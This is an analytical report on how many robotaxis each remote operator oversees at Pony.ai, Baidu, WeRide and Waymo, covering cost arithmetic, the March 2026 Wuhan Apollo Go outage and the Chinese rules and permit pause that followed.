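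## How many cars each operator oversees in practice, and what the numbers mean

Pony.ai has told investors that one "remote assistant", its name for a remote operator, can look after thirty cars, ten times the limit in the national guideline. No published city rule is known to allow more than three cars per operator, so it matters whether Pony.ai staffs its service this way and, if so, on what authority.

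### Pony.ai's target of 1:30

On the *PONY Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) in August, Pony.ai's chief executive, James Peng, said the company was confident of reaching a ratio of 1:30 by the end of the year, meaning that one remote assistant would be "capable of monitoring" thirty vehicles. At the time, Pony.ai had built just over 200 cars of its newest generation and wanted a total fleet of 1,000 by December.

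By November the fleet had passed 900 cars. The technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the company was still on track for one operator per 30 cars by year-end. Lou attributed this to better software, which let the cars recognize more of the complicated scenes that had previously made them request help.

It is unclear whether Pony.ai met the deadline. In March 2026, Lou said on the *Fourth Quarter and Full Year 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2026) that the company's safety record was "improving remote assistant efficiency", but gave no number. The fleet had 1,446 cars at the time, according to Caixin Global's *Pony AI achieves per vehicle profit milestone in two cities* (2026), and 1,975 by the end of June, according to AutoTechInsight's *Pony.ai reports second-quarter robo-taxi revenue up 691.2% to $12.1 million* (2026). Management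 gave no ratio on the May call either, and in August Lou said only that the ratio had "improved significantly".

The most informative figures on how many cars each operator oversees come from a September 2026 article on 虎嗅网. Pony.ai told the reporters that one remote assistant covered about 20 cars when the Guangzhou service broke even in late 2025, and that 1:30, or one assistant to 30 cars, was now possible in terms of "technical capability".

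Pony.ai announced the Guangzhou result on the November call in which Lou described 1:30 as on track, so the working ratio was about 1:20 only weeks before the deadline. Almost nine months after the deadline, the company was still saying that it could operate at 1:30, not that it did so on ordinary shifts. The summary at the top of the article leaves out that qualifier and reports an improvement from 1:20 to 1:30, so quoting it presents a capability as normal practice.

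| Date | Pony.ai's worldwide robotaxi fleet | Cars per remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Just over 200 of the newest generation, plus older cars | 30 expected by year-end |
| November 2025 | Over 900 | "On track" for 30; about 20 in practice at around this time |
| March 2026 | 1,446 | No figure |
| May 2026 | Over 1,700 | No figure |
| August 2026 | 2,000 | "Improved significantly" |
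| September 2026 | 2,768 | 30 possible in "technical capability" |

### Three people for every 100 cars

On the August 2026 call, Lou also said that Pony.ai needs only three people for every 100 robotaxis to keep daily operations running. That is about 33 cars per person, but it does not necessarily mean that the company had reached its target.

The context suggests that the three people do depot work instead. An analyst had asked about remote assistance, vehicle use, charging and maintenance together. According to the transcript from Pony AI, Lou compared the three people with taxi drivers, who handle everything "from cleaning, charging, to daily maintenance", and gave the example of a car that returns to the depot, finds a free charger and parks itself. An analysis of Pony.ai's results that 虎嗅网 published in November 2026 noted that public information does not settle whether the three include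 remote assistants, engineers or head-office staff.

If the number refers to employees, it is also too small to include a round-the-clock remote team. Keeping one seat filled day and night takes about 4.2 employees working 40-hour weeks, so three employees could not staff even one seat, and 100 cars need four seats at 1:30. If Lou meant three people on duty at any moment, they could just about watch 100 cars remotely, but nobody would be left to clean and charge the cars. The figure is therefore a poor basis for comparison with the guideline.

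### Baidu, WeRide and a delivery company

The number of cars each Apollo Go operator oversees in ordinary service has not been established. The 1:1 ratio in its 2020 Beijing tests does not indicate the current ratio, because the service has grown so much since then. Baidu has more reason than Pony.ai to limit the number of cars per operator, since an operator who is steering one car cannot attend to another.

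WeRide's ratio is not established either. In the interview *对话文远知行创始人兼CEO韩旭*, its chief executive, Han Xu, complained that the industry has many impressive terms but few objective tests, and argued that carmakers should not judge their own performance. He proposed that a robotaxi company should qualify only if it has run at least 100 cars for the public, with no staff on board, for more than half a year without an at-fault crash. By his count, only Waymo, WeRide, Baidu and Pony.ai qualify.

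The standard sets no limit on remote help, so a company with one operator per car and a company with one operator for fifty cars could both pass it, even though the first would have much less capable software or much more cautious managers. Han's test for whether a city is profitable is more useful here. It includes the cost of local staff, so a company could not improve the result by leaving out the cost of its remote operators.

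Some fleets that don't carry passengers have far more vehicles per operator. Neolix, a Chinese company with about 27,000 driverless delivery vehicles, has one operator for about every 50 vehicles, its chief executive, Yu Enyuan, told Huxiu (虎嗅网). Yu would like to exceed 100 vehicles per operator within a few years. Neolix may not count its staff in the same way as Pony.ai. Overseeing its vehicles is also easier in one important respect, because operators never have to decide whether a passenger can safely get out of a stuck vehicle on an elevated road.

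### What a looser ratio saves

Robotaxi companies care about this ratio because it strongly affects how many operators they must employ. At 1:3, a fleet of 1,000 cars running around the clock needs 334 operators on duty, which takes about 1,400 employees at 4.2 per seat. At 1:30, the same fleet needs 34 operators on duty and about 143 employees.

The nearest available wage figure comes from Li Cheng, the in-vehicle safety operator in Wuhan, whose account implies pay of about 4,400 to 6,600 yuan a month. Remote assistants in Shenzhen and Guangzhou may well earn more. The figures below are illustrative rather than any company's actual costs, and they leave out holidays, employer's insurance contributions, office rent and equipment.

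| Ratio | Operators on duty for 1,000 cars | Employees | Operator pay per car per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1,000 | 4,200 | 616 to 924 yuan |
| 1:3 | 334 | About 1,400 | 206 to 309 yuan |
| 1:20 | 50 | 210 | 31 to 46 yuan |
| 1:30 | 34 | About 143 | 21 to 31 yuan |

These costs are large compared with what a car earns. Pony.ai's finance chief, Leo Wang, said on the *Third Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* that the company's newest cars each brought in 299 yuan a day in Guangzhou after discounts and refunds. In Shenzhen the figure was 338 yuan in February 2026. Operators would cost 61 to 91 percent of the Shenzhen revenue at a ratio of 1:3, and 6 to 9 percent at 1:30.

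Moving from 1:3 to 1:20 saves at least 175 yuan in wages per car per day, but moving from 1:20 to 1:30 saves only another 10 to 15 yuan. The 1:30 target may therefore matter more as a signal to investors that the software is improving.

### Checking Pony.ai's figures

The same arithmetic can test whether Pony.ai's ratio is believable. The company said its Guangzhou service had broken even per car, meaning a car's daily revenue covered its direct costs, including remote assistance, charging, insurance, maintenance and depreciation.

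The company's figures allow a rough estimate of that loss of value. On the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call*, Pony.ai said that it aimed to cut the cost of a car's parts to below 230,000 yuan by mid-2027, so the cars of 2025 presumably cost more. It designed the driving equipment to last 600,000 kilometers. At 300 kilometers a day, the distance Lou gives for a typical ride-hailing car, the equipment would last 2,000 days, and the car would lose at least 115 yuan of value a day.

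If operators cost another 206 yuan, the cheapest case at 1:3, the two items total 321 yuan. That exceeds the 299 yuan a Guangzhou car earned, even before electricity, insurance and cleaning. At 1:20 the two items total about 146 to 161 yuan, leaving roughly 140 to 150 yuan for other costs. The estimate is rough, because a car that drives less lasts longer and a car on a charger needs no watching. Still, Pony.ai could hardly have broken even in Guangzhou with one operator for every three cars, so either each operator oversaw many more cars or the company's accounts were incomplete.

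Staff numbers support the same conclusion. Pony.ai had 481 employees in operations at the end of 2025, according to the November analysis on 虎嗅网, which took the figure from the company's annual report. Even if all of them were remote assistants, they could have filled only about 114 seats around the clock, enough for some 340 cars at 1:3. The fleet had by then grown to more than 1,159 cars, according to AAP's *Pony.ai Expands Robotaxi Commercialization With ATBB*. That many cars would need about 244 remote assistants at 1:20 and about 164 at 1:30, and either number would leave some of the 481 for other work.

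This check is also imperfect, because some of the cars were new and perhaps not yet in service, and the annual report's headcount would not include contractors or a partner's employees. Partners ran few of the cars at the time, though. Both checks suggest that the ratio Pony.ai gave investors was roughly right, but neither is precise enough to distinguish 1:20 from 1:30.

### How 1:30 fits with a limit of three

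The national guideline probably does not bind Pony.ai's level 4 cars, so the company's operator-to-vehicle ratio probably does not directly contradict it. But the guideline is still the only national benchmark, so other explanations for the gap are worth considering.

Pony.ai's job title is the most obvious of these. The guideline limits the number of cars per remote *safety operator*, who must be able to take control, whereas a remote *assistant* only gives guidance. In theory the company could employ both, with one safety operator for every three cars and one assistant for every thirty. But it would then need ten times as many safety operators as assistants, and its fares are too low and its headcount too small for that. In November 2025, Wang listed the costs of running a car and included remote assistance but no other remote staff. 虎嗅网 calls the same item "remote safety operators" in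 its list of Pony.ai's costs and then uses "remote assistant" when it gives the ratio, which suggests that both terms refer to the same employees.

Calling its remote staff assistants would not help Pony.ai much in law either. The guideline sets a *minimum* number of remote safety operators. If it applied to Pony.ai and the company had only assistants, the company would have no safety operators and would be further from compliance. The distinction works better as an argument about safety, because a car that never hands over the driving may need less human attention than one that does. A regulator could reasonably write a looser rule for such cars, but no Chinese regulator is known to have done so.

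An average across cities does not explain the gap, even if some of the other countries where Pony.ai operates accept looser ratios than Chinese cities do. A fleet of 1,000 cars at an average of 1:30 has 34 operators, and 100 cars at 1:3 would need all of them, leaving none for the other 900. So at most about a tenth of the fleet could be meeting the limit of three cars per operator, but the great majority of Pony.ai's cars were in China when it set the target.

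The ratio could also be misleading if a company counts parked cars, which raises the number of cars per operator. For 1:30 across the whole fleet to mean 1:3 on the road, only one car in ten could be running at any moment, so the average car would run 2.4 hours a day. Pony.ai's cars in Guangzhou completed 23 rides a day each. Fitting those into 2.4 hours would leave about six minutes per ride, including the drive to the pick-up point. New cars still waiting for permits might double the number of cars per operator, but parked cars could not raise it tenfold in a service that runs day and night.

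The permits themselves are mostly unpublished and may allow a looser ratio or set none. Pony.ai told its investors openly about both the target and its progress, which would be odd if it thought it was breaking a permit condition. Unpublicized permission, or a permit without a ratio, is therefore somewhat more likely than a breach. The phrase "technical capability" would fit a company whose software could manage thirty cars per assistant but whose permits keep it at a lower number, or one that had missed its target.

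If Shanghai adopts its draft limit of three cars per operator and Pony.ai keeps its service there, the company will have to employ several times as many remote staff for its Shanghai cars or persuade the city to change the rule.

### When two cars need help at once

The usual objection to assigning many cars to each operator is that one car may need help while the operator is busy with another. If each car independently needed help 1 percent of the time (a made-up figure), the chance of two or more needing it at once would be about 0.03 percent for three cars and 3.6 percent for thirty. The chance rises about 120 times for a tenfold increase in cars because the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of cars.

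For example, a car that drives 300 kilometers a day and needs five minutes of help every 100 kilometers would need 15 minutes of help a day, or about 1 percent of 24 hours.

The same figures are a reason not to assign each operator only a few cars. An operator with three such cars would be busy for less than two minutes an hour and would spend the rest of the shift watching cars that didn't need help. Few people can stay alert like that. With thirty cars, the operator would be busy for about 18 minutes an hour, which is a more natural pace of work, although the quiet periods would still be long.

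The overlap calculation assumes that each operator has a fixed group of cars. Baidu's dispatch system, as its engineers described it in 2021, instead sends each request to a free cockpit, which makes a shortage of operators far less likely. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, ten on average would need help at any moment, and a 1:30 ratio would provide 34 operators. The chance that more than 34 cars would need help at once is less than one in a billion. On these assumptions, 1:30 is more than enough, and a limit of three cars per operator would leave more than 300 operators idle on average.

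When operators are pooled, however, the one who answers has probably not been watching that car and must first work out what is happening. Ten extra seconds hardly matter for a Pony.ai car that has stopped and is waiting for advice, but they matter a great deal if a remote driver has to take over a car between two streams of merging traffic. A ratio that provides ample supervision at one company can therefore be dangerous at another.

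### When one fault stops many cars

These small probabilities are no guide when one fault stops cars all over a city, as happened in Wuhan in March 2026.

Suppose a fault stops 100 cars in a fleet of 1,000 and each needs five minutes of an operator's time. At a ratio of 1:3, 334 operators are on duty and every car gets an answer at once. At 1:30, there are 34 operators and the last cars wait about ten minutes. If the fault stops all 1,000 cars, the last ones wait ten minutes at 1:3 and almost two and a half hours at 1:30. These numbers are invented, but the second case resembles the incident that kept Yu, the Pony.ai remote assistant, busy for several hours.

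A less dramatic event can also overwhelm a small team. If heavy rain raised each car's need for help from 1 percent of the time to 5 percent, 50 of the fleet's 1,000 cars would need an operator at any moment, but there are only 34 operators. The queue would keep growing until the rain stopped. A team of 334 would have enough operators for all 50 cars.

Pony.ai tries to prevent some problems that affect many cars at once before they reach an operator. Lou told investors on the May 2026 call that its dispatch system staggers cars heading in the same direction so they do not all reach a junction at once. When one car finds a road closed, the system warns the rest of the fleet. This should help with concerts, roadworks and rush hours. It does not protect against a fault in the dispatch system itself, and may add to the risk because more cars depend on the same software.

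A company can prepare for a rare failure without paying 300 people to sit through quiet shifts. It can keep trained staff on call, move employees over from other jobs, or design the cars so that a long wait is harmless. In such failures, the cars' stopping places matter more than the operator-to-vehicle ratio.

### Does better software justify more cars per operator?

The arithmetic supports Pony.ai's argument that better software lets each operator oversee more cars. If each car needs help 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that two or more of thirty cars need it at once is about 0.04 percent, close to the 0.03 percent for three cars that each need help 1 percent of the time. If cars need help a tenth as often, each operator can oversee roughly ten times as many with about the same chance of overlapping requests.

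Pony.ai has not shown how rarely its cars request help. Its statements to investors about the ratio omit how many requests the cars make per 1,000 kilometers, how long each one takes, how quickly an assistant answers and how many go unanswered. Baidu and WeRide are not known to have published such figures for their Chinese fleets either.

In March 2026, Wang told Wallstreetcn that a common measure, "miles per intervention", loses its meaning at level 4 because there is no human driver to intervene (*The Other Side of Pony AI's Commercialization Push*, 2026). He recommended looking at fleet size, the accident rate and the remote assistance ratio instead.

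Wang is right that a count of driver takeovers cannot describe a car with no driver, but remote staff still step in, and Pony.ai presumably counts how often. The remote assistance ratio is a poor substitute for that count because it depends on staffing. A company could double the number of cars per assistant by sending half of its assistants home, without improving the software. The ratio is useful for judging the software only alongside the number of requests and the time each car waits for an answer.

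Insurance premiums offer some indirect evidence about how the ratio affects safety. Pony.ai reported with its third-quarter results in November 2026 that, after the latest renewal, the premium for one of its newest cars fell to about 40 percent of that for a taxi with a driver, from about 50 percent in 2025. Insurers have money at stake and can see the claims, and they were covering the cars with however many remote assistants the company had on duty. If a looser ratio had led to many more expensive crashes, premiums should have risen.

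That is limited evidence in the company's favor. Insurers pay for damage and injuries, so a car that blocks a junction for twenty minutes or leaves a passenger waiting may cost them nothing. A premium based on past claims is also weak evidence of the risk of rare failures that have not happened yet. And because it reflects the whole service, it doesn't show how much the software contributes and how much the people watching it do.

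Data on the cars, however complete, cannot show how many of them one person can supervise well. That requires an experiment in which one operator watches several cars, researchers choose when some of them run into trouble, and they record how long the operator takes to notice, understand the scene and respond correctly. They would have to repeat it with different numbers of cars and over whole shifts, since an operator who copes well for half an hour may not do so in the seventh hour. The Hungarian remote driving trial does not answer the question because it had one driver and one car. None of the three Chinese companies is known to have published such an experiment with its own remote staff, so no public test of operators supports either the guideline's figure of three cars per operator or Pony.ai's thirty.

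The ratio may soon become harder to interpret. Pony.ai plans to begin large-scale operation of a driverless light truck in early 2027, and Peng said on the May 2026 call that the trucks would use the same remote assistance as the robotaxis. One assistant might then oversee twenty taxis and ten trucks at once. Pony.ai could report this as 1:20 if it counts only the taxis, or 1:30 if it counts all the vehicles.

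## The Wuhan outage of March 2026 and the rules that followed

On 31 March 2026, a failure stopped at least 100 Apollo Go cars in Wuhan. The outage is the best public test so far of what remote operators can do when many cars need help at once, and it led regulators to pause new robotaxi permits across China.

### The evening of 31 March

The outage began shortly before 9 p.m. A passenger surnamed Zhou got into a car at about 8:30, according to City News Service's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Paralyzed in Wuhan, Stranding Passengers*. The car kept warning her of a problem and advising her not to open the door, and after a little more than ten minutes it stopped on an elevated road. The traffic police began receiving reports at 8:57, according to Spooky's *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (2026).

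A traffic police officer cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) said at least 100 cars had stopped. In July, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* put the number at 80 to 100, on the Second and Third Ring Roads and other main roads. Baidu had hundreds of cars in the city, so either many kept running or nobody counted those that stopped without causing problems.

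Lu Guanggu's car stopped on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road, with large trucks passing on both sides. He repeatedly called the number on the rear-seat screen, but the system hung up each time. When he got through to a hotline, an agent promised to send a specialist. Nobody had come after almost an hour, so he called the police. Officers arrived with an Apollo Go driver at about 11 p.m., roughly two hours after the car had stopped, and escorted him off the road.

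Passing traffic police rescued Zhou after she had waited an hour and a half for a specialist who never came. She said she still had to pay the full fare. The passenger who left a stopped car after ten minutes that evening was much luckier, having reached an agent quickly and been able to walk away.

Lu told Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* that his doors opened too, but he stayed inside because of the traffic. Spooky reports that some passengers could not open their doors, but does not name them.

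The police reported no injuries. Videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars from behind, and 凤凰网 later reported several such crashes. The exact number is unclear.

Baidu's customer service staff seem to have known little about the outage. One agent told City News Service that they were unaware of any widespread malfunction and could look into a case only with a vehicle number. Another told Wang that service in Wuhan had resumed, although on 1 April customer service confirmed that Apollo Go had stopped taking orders throughout the city.

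It is unclear how Baidu cleared most of the cars. Even Lu's accounts differ. He told City News Service that the SOS system was useless while he was stuck in the middle of the road, but he told Wang that the car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded. Both could be true if the system responded late and the car could still move after a long wait, either on its own or under somebody's control.

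### What is known about the cause

The Wuhan traffic police published the only official finding early on 1 April. They attributed the stoppage to a "system failure", called this a preliminary judgment and said the investigation was continuing. They did not specify whether the failure was in the cars, the network or Baidu's servers.

On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau told reporters that the authorities would publish their findings, according to FintecDaily. As of December 2026, no published findings are publicly known, and Baidu has not published a cause.

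The theory of a lost connection began with Baidu's support channels. About half an hour after Lu's car stopped, it played a recorded message citing a "network issue", and an agent gave another passenger a similar explanation. Neither explanation was a considered statement by the company, and a network fault is an easy explanation for a call center to give.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that because so many cars stopped at once, a communication breakdown between the cars and Baidu's backend was more likely than a driving software failure. DigiconAsia's *China authorities pause robotaxi licenses after unexplained Wuhan vehicle outage* (2026) reported in May that the cars had lost their connection. By July, 凤凰网 had stated as fact, without citing an investigation, that the cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and that this had triggered a stop in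 place.

Zhu shows that the cars probably shared a fault, but it was not necessarily in the link. A bad software update, a corrupted map or a wrong command from the server could also stop a hundred cars within minutes. FintecDaily reported that Apollo Go had already suspended service in August 2024 because of a map fault.

A general failure of the mobile network is unlikely, since passengers were calling hotlines and the police on their own phones. At least one in-car SOS call also got through. If the connection did fail, the fault was more likely in Baidu's servers or in the cars' access to them.

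A lawsuit over one of the rear-end crashes might reveal more. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued guidance that lets courts require operators to hand over complete automated-driving records when needed to determine the cause of a crash, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a running guide to the country's rules.

### What remote operators could have done

A hundred robotaxis can all stop in the road within the same half hour, which does not happen with human taxi drivers. eWeek's *Baidu Robotaxi Failure Strands Riders in Wuhan* quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, as telling the BBC that society needs to understand "entirely new types of risk". Remote oversight is supposed to help when a car cannot handle a situation, but it may depend on the same servers and connections that have just failed.

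If the link itself failed, operators could neither see the road nor steer, because Baidu's takeover sequence needs live video from the car and commands sent back to it. Having one operator per car would not have helped. Remote assistance would have failed too, because a suggested path travels over the same connection. A second mobile link helps if one phone network goes down, but not if both links lead to a server that has crashed.

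Operators could still have helped without a link to the cars. Losing contact with a hundred cars at once would have alerted them to a problem. Baidu presumably had each car's last position and the phone number on each booking, so staff could have called the passengers, advised them whether to stay inside, and given the police a list of the cars, with those on elevated roads first. Yu, the remote assistant at Pony.ai, did some of this work during her company's incident. Neither Lu nor Zhou mentions receiving such a call.

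A shortage of operators does not easily explain the waits. If the link worked and the fault was in the driving software, Baidu's operators might have driven the cars away one at a time, and more operators would have shortened the queue. But if each car took five minutes, one operator could move 24 cars in two hours, and five could move 100. Even with one operator for every 30 cars, Baidu would have had seven on duty for its fleet of at least 200 in Wuhan. It is more likely that the operators could not reach the cars, that the cars would not respond, or that Baidu did not want to move them before it understood the fault.

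Passengers described a shortage of people to answer the phone and people to come to the car. If a ground support team needed 40 minutes to reach and move each car, it could clear three cars in two hours, and clearing 100 cars in that time would take 34 teams. The number of teams Baidu had on duty that night is not established. A ratio of remote operators to cars doesn't count phone staff or ground teams, so a company could meet the 1:3 guideline and still leave a passenger on an elevated road for two hours.

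Police officers provided some of the missing help, as they had in San Francisco after the December 2025 power cut. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of that city's emergency management department, complained that responders were becoming "default roadside assistance" for Waymo's cars (Gioino, 2026, *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*).

### Why the cars stopped in traffic lanes

A car's cameras, lidar, computer and brakes still work when it loses the link, so it should be able to continue to the next exit, or at least pull over, instead of stopping in its lane. Zhu said the cars should ideally have moved to the roadside.

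If the lost-connection theory is right, Baidu's cars stopped where they were because of a design choice or a defect in carrying it out. One argument for stopping in place is that changing lanes takes more judgment than braking, and a company may not want a car to attempt it during a fault that nobody yet understands. That argument is much weaker on a fast elevated road, where a stationary car is a serious hazard.

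If a shared software fault stopped the cars from planning a path, they may have been able only to brake. The remedy would then be a separate onboard backup system that can still find a safe place to stop. The public evidence does not show which of these happened.

In either case, the stops are relevant to the dispute about levels of automation, because by Bryant Walker Smith's reasoning, a car that waits in a dangerous place for someone to rescue it is arguably level 3. Lu's car was in a dangerous place, and the rescue took about two hours.

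Pony.ai's technology chief, Tiancheng Lou, said on the *First Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* in May that his company's cars did not have this weakness. He said they could keep driving without a network and pull over by themselves, "avoiding traffic congestion and rear-end crashes". Pony.ai competes with Baidu, whose Wuhan service was suspended at the time, and no outside test of Lou's claim is publicly known.

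Lou's design would protect passengers well against a lost connection. It may not protect them against a faulty update sent to every car, because the main system and its backup might both receive the update.

### The permit pause and the safety reviews

In April the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and two other agencies called a meeting with officials from cities that had robotaxis or automated driving pilots. The agencies told local governments to carry out full self-reviews and improve safety monitoring. On 29 April, Bloomberg reported the meeting and a nationwide suspension of new permits for level 4 vehicles. The Star reprinted the article as *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*.

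Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new test projects or expand to new cities. The pause did not stop existing services. Pony.ai and WeRide said their Chinese services were operating normally, while Baidu's Wuhan service remained suspended during the investigation.

The ministries never publicly announced the pause. The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* noted that Bloomberg relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter and that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Later reporting supports Bloomberg's account. According to 虎嗅网, the business magazine Caixin found that regulators had ordered industry self-checks and that expansion had slowed at several companies.

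Pony.ai's worldwide fleet nevertheless grew by more than 500 cars between March and the end of June. This does not disprove the pause, because some of those cars may have been abroad or not yet in service.

Regulators had also frozen approvals for several months in late 2024, after people in Wuhan protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs. The 2026 pause was about safety and ended after a review, which was complete by late June. Some cities then gradually began issuing permits again, according to Bloomberg's sources in *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (The Star, 24 July 2026). One of the first permits went to Momenta, a Chinese automated driving company, for trials in Shenzhen.

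The terms on which permits resumed are not public, so it is unclear whether companies had to hire more remote operators, add ground support staff or show that their cars could pull over without a connection. Each city may have set its own conditions.

Baidu's service had also stopped in several other cities, and its recovery was slower and uneven. By late June, Apollo Go was running normally in Shenzhen, Chongqing, Chengdu and Suzhou but not in Nanjing or Hefei, according to *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026). The returning cars carried a new card showing passengers where to find the emergency door release and escape hammer. In Wuhan, a resident saw rows of Apollo Go cars parked under covers.

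Residents began to see the cars on Wuhan's streets again in early July, some with safety drivers. 凤凰网 reported a partial reopening in August, after which users in the Caidian district told FintecDaily that they waited a long time without getting a car. Around the time of Baidu's third-quarter results on 16 November, local officials were still describing road tests ahead of a return to commercial pilots. The suspension has therefore only partly ended, and no published document sets out what Baidu must do to end the rest.

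On 18 August, Baidu updated its customer terms to list network failure, interrupted communications, hacking and power failure as known risks that a passenger accepts by ordering a ride.

### The mandatory national standard

On 4 August 2026 the industry ministry announced GB 44721-2026, China's first mandatory safety standard for level 3 and level 4 driving systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. The ministry had published a draft for comment in February, before the Wuhan outage, so the standard was not simply a response to it.

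The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking, according to Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). Manufacturers must test their systems in simulation, on closed sites and on roads. The system must drive at least as safely as a competent and attentive human. The rules follow a global regulation that a United Nations body adopted in June with China's support, according to The Straits Times' *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

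The clearest account of the rules on remote staff concerns the "approval draft", which the ministry opened for comment from 17 to 24 June. 王 reports that the draft allowed remote assistance for level 4 cars but did not let the system rely on it for the "dynamic driving task", the real-time work of steering, braking, accelerating and responding to traffic. If communication became unstable or remote assistance failed, the car's own system had to handle the situation, for example by making a safe stop. In principle, the system could not switch itself off while the car was moving, except to hand over to a few preset functions such as a safe stop.

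An approval draft is close to final, but the issued standard may not have kept all of these clauses. The ministry's August summary, as Xinhua reported it, does not mention remote assistance or loss of connection.

Sun Hang, one of the standard's drafters, told Xinhua that a level 4 car's minimal risk strategy aims to stop it in a safe area where it does not obstruct traffic. A level 3 car need only aim for the side of the road, clear of traffic. A stop in the middle of the Third Ring Road meets neither goal, but a car with a badly damaged system may be unable to do better.

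Pony.ai's guidance-only design, at least as Lou describes it, would fit the draft's clauses. Baidu might be able to continue remote driving, since an operator could probably move a car that had stopped safely by itself. A car that depended on the operator to get it out of danger would be much harder to defend under the draft.

The standard may be slow to affect today's robotaxis, because it sets a baseline for product approval and most of them run on test or demonstration permits. A city can apply the standard to these cars through its own rules. Shanghai's consultation draft, for example, required level 4 cars in the demonstration application stage to meet the national technical requirements for product approval. Under such a clause, a robotaxi would have to meet the new standard even without formal product approval.

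### Whether the 2026 rules changed the ratio

No official summary of the mandatory standard mentions an operator-to-vehicle ratio. The standard regulates cars and their manufacturers, so a staffing limit would be unusual there. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* gives the standard's main terms. After the outage, two cities wrote ratios into their rules, both within the national guideline's limit of three cars per operator.

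| Rule | In force from | Remote work | Cars per remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| National standard GB 44721-2026 | 1 July 2027 | Approval draft allowed assistance, but the car could not rely on it to drive | None in official summaries |
| Jiangmen's testing and demonstration rules | 25 September 2026 | Remote supervision | At most three |
| Shanghai's testing and demonstration measures | 30 October 2026 | Staff sent to a stuck driverless car within 15 minutes | One by default, up to three with approval |
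| Chongqing's regulation | 1 November 2026 | Operators may take over through a cloud platform | Not established |

Shanghai's measures finalize the draft that proposed a default of 1:1, so that ratio is now a rule. Companies there cannot apply Pony.ai's target of one assistant for thirty cars to test and demonstration cars with nobody on board. Chongqing also no longer relies on its 2022 rules, which required a driver in the driver's seat.

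The largest change between Shanghai's draft and its final measures is the deadline for sending ground staff to a driverless car that cannot move, which fell from two hours to 15 minutes. No published explanation links this change to Wuhan, but it addresses Lu and Zhou's complaints more directly than a tighter operator-to-vehicle ratio would. As summarized, the deadline is for sending someone, so a passenger may still wait longer than 15 minutes for help to arrive. If 100 cars stopped at once, a company would need enough people on call to send someone to each within 15 minutes.

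## How the American approach differs

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in six American cities in February 2026 and about 70 remote staff on duty. Under the Chinese guideline of at most three cars per operator, the same fleet would need about 1,000 operators. Waymo needs fewer people partly because its staff respond to queries from the cars while the software does the driving. American law also gives companies much more freedom over staffing.

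### How a Waymo car gets advice

When a scene is ambiguous to a Waymo car's software, the car can send a question to an employee. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares this to phoning a friend. At a construction site with oddly placed cones, for example, the question may be which lane the cones close. The employee sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed.

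The employee can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The car's software checks the proposal against what its sensors detect and can reject it. The software keeps working on the problem while it waits.

More detail became public in early 2026, when Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies about their remote staff. All seven replied by letter, including Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks. According to Waymo's letter, its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an employee answers. Software assigns each request to an available employee certified for that type of question, who usually deals with it in seconds and returns to a common pool.

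Waymo's remote assistance staff therefore do not watch particular cars. The Chinese draft operating standard has operators monitor a car throughout normal operation, so they might notice a problem its software has missed. A Waymo car that does not recognize it is in trouble will not ask for advice. Other people can sometimes step in. When Smith rode in San Francisco in early 2025, a passenger support agent was able to tell the car to pull over, but this depends on a passenger being in the car and asking.

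### One blocked street, two methods

In Waymo's published example of a complex case, its car has to make way for a truck on a narrow, blocked street. The car normally avoids private driveways, but an employee suggests using one to make room. In its letter, Waymo adds, apparently about the same episode, that the car delayed following a suggestion because a cyclist was about to enter its path.

The table applies Waymo's method and Baidu's to this street. The Baidu column relies mainly on the company's accounts from 2020 and 2021.

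| Stage | Waymo | Baidu |
|---|---|---|
| The car is stuck | It sends a question and keeps looking for its own way out | It sends a request, which a dispatch system assigns to a remote cockpit |
| A person responds | An employee suggests backing up and using the driveway | An operator takes control and reverses with a steering wheel and pedals |
| A cyclist approaches | The car detects the cyclist and waits | The operator has to see the cyclist on a screen and brake; whether the car would also brake by itself is undisclosed |
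| The connection fails | The car keeps control and can look for a place to pull over | The car's system has to take emergency action partway through the operator's maneuver |
| The truck has passed | The employee proposes a path back into the street, and the car drives it | The operator drives clear and restarts the automated system |

If the car's software could not carry out the maneuver at all, Baidu's operator could still reverse the car, but Waymo would have to send roadside staff to drive it away.

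### Seventy people for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per agent, more than Pony.ai's target of 30. Both Waymo figures have probably changed since.

The 3,000 cars include those parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 38,000 kilometers an hour on average across the fleet. If they averaged 25 to 30 km/h including stops at traffic lights, between 1,300 and 1,500 were driving at any moment, or 18 to 22 per agent. This is close to the 20 cars per assistant that Pony.ai gave for late 2025, although Pony.ai may count its cars differently.

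The figures also limit how much help the cars can get. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of work a week, and Waymo gave over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the agents were never idle, they could spend an average of at most about 106 seconds on each ride. That is too little time for a person to drive the cars for much of the trip, but it would allow an average of one or two short questions per ride.

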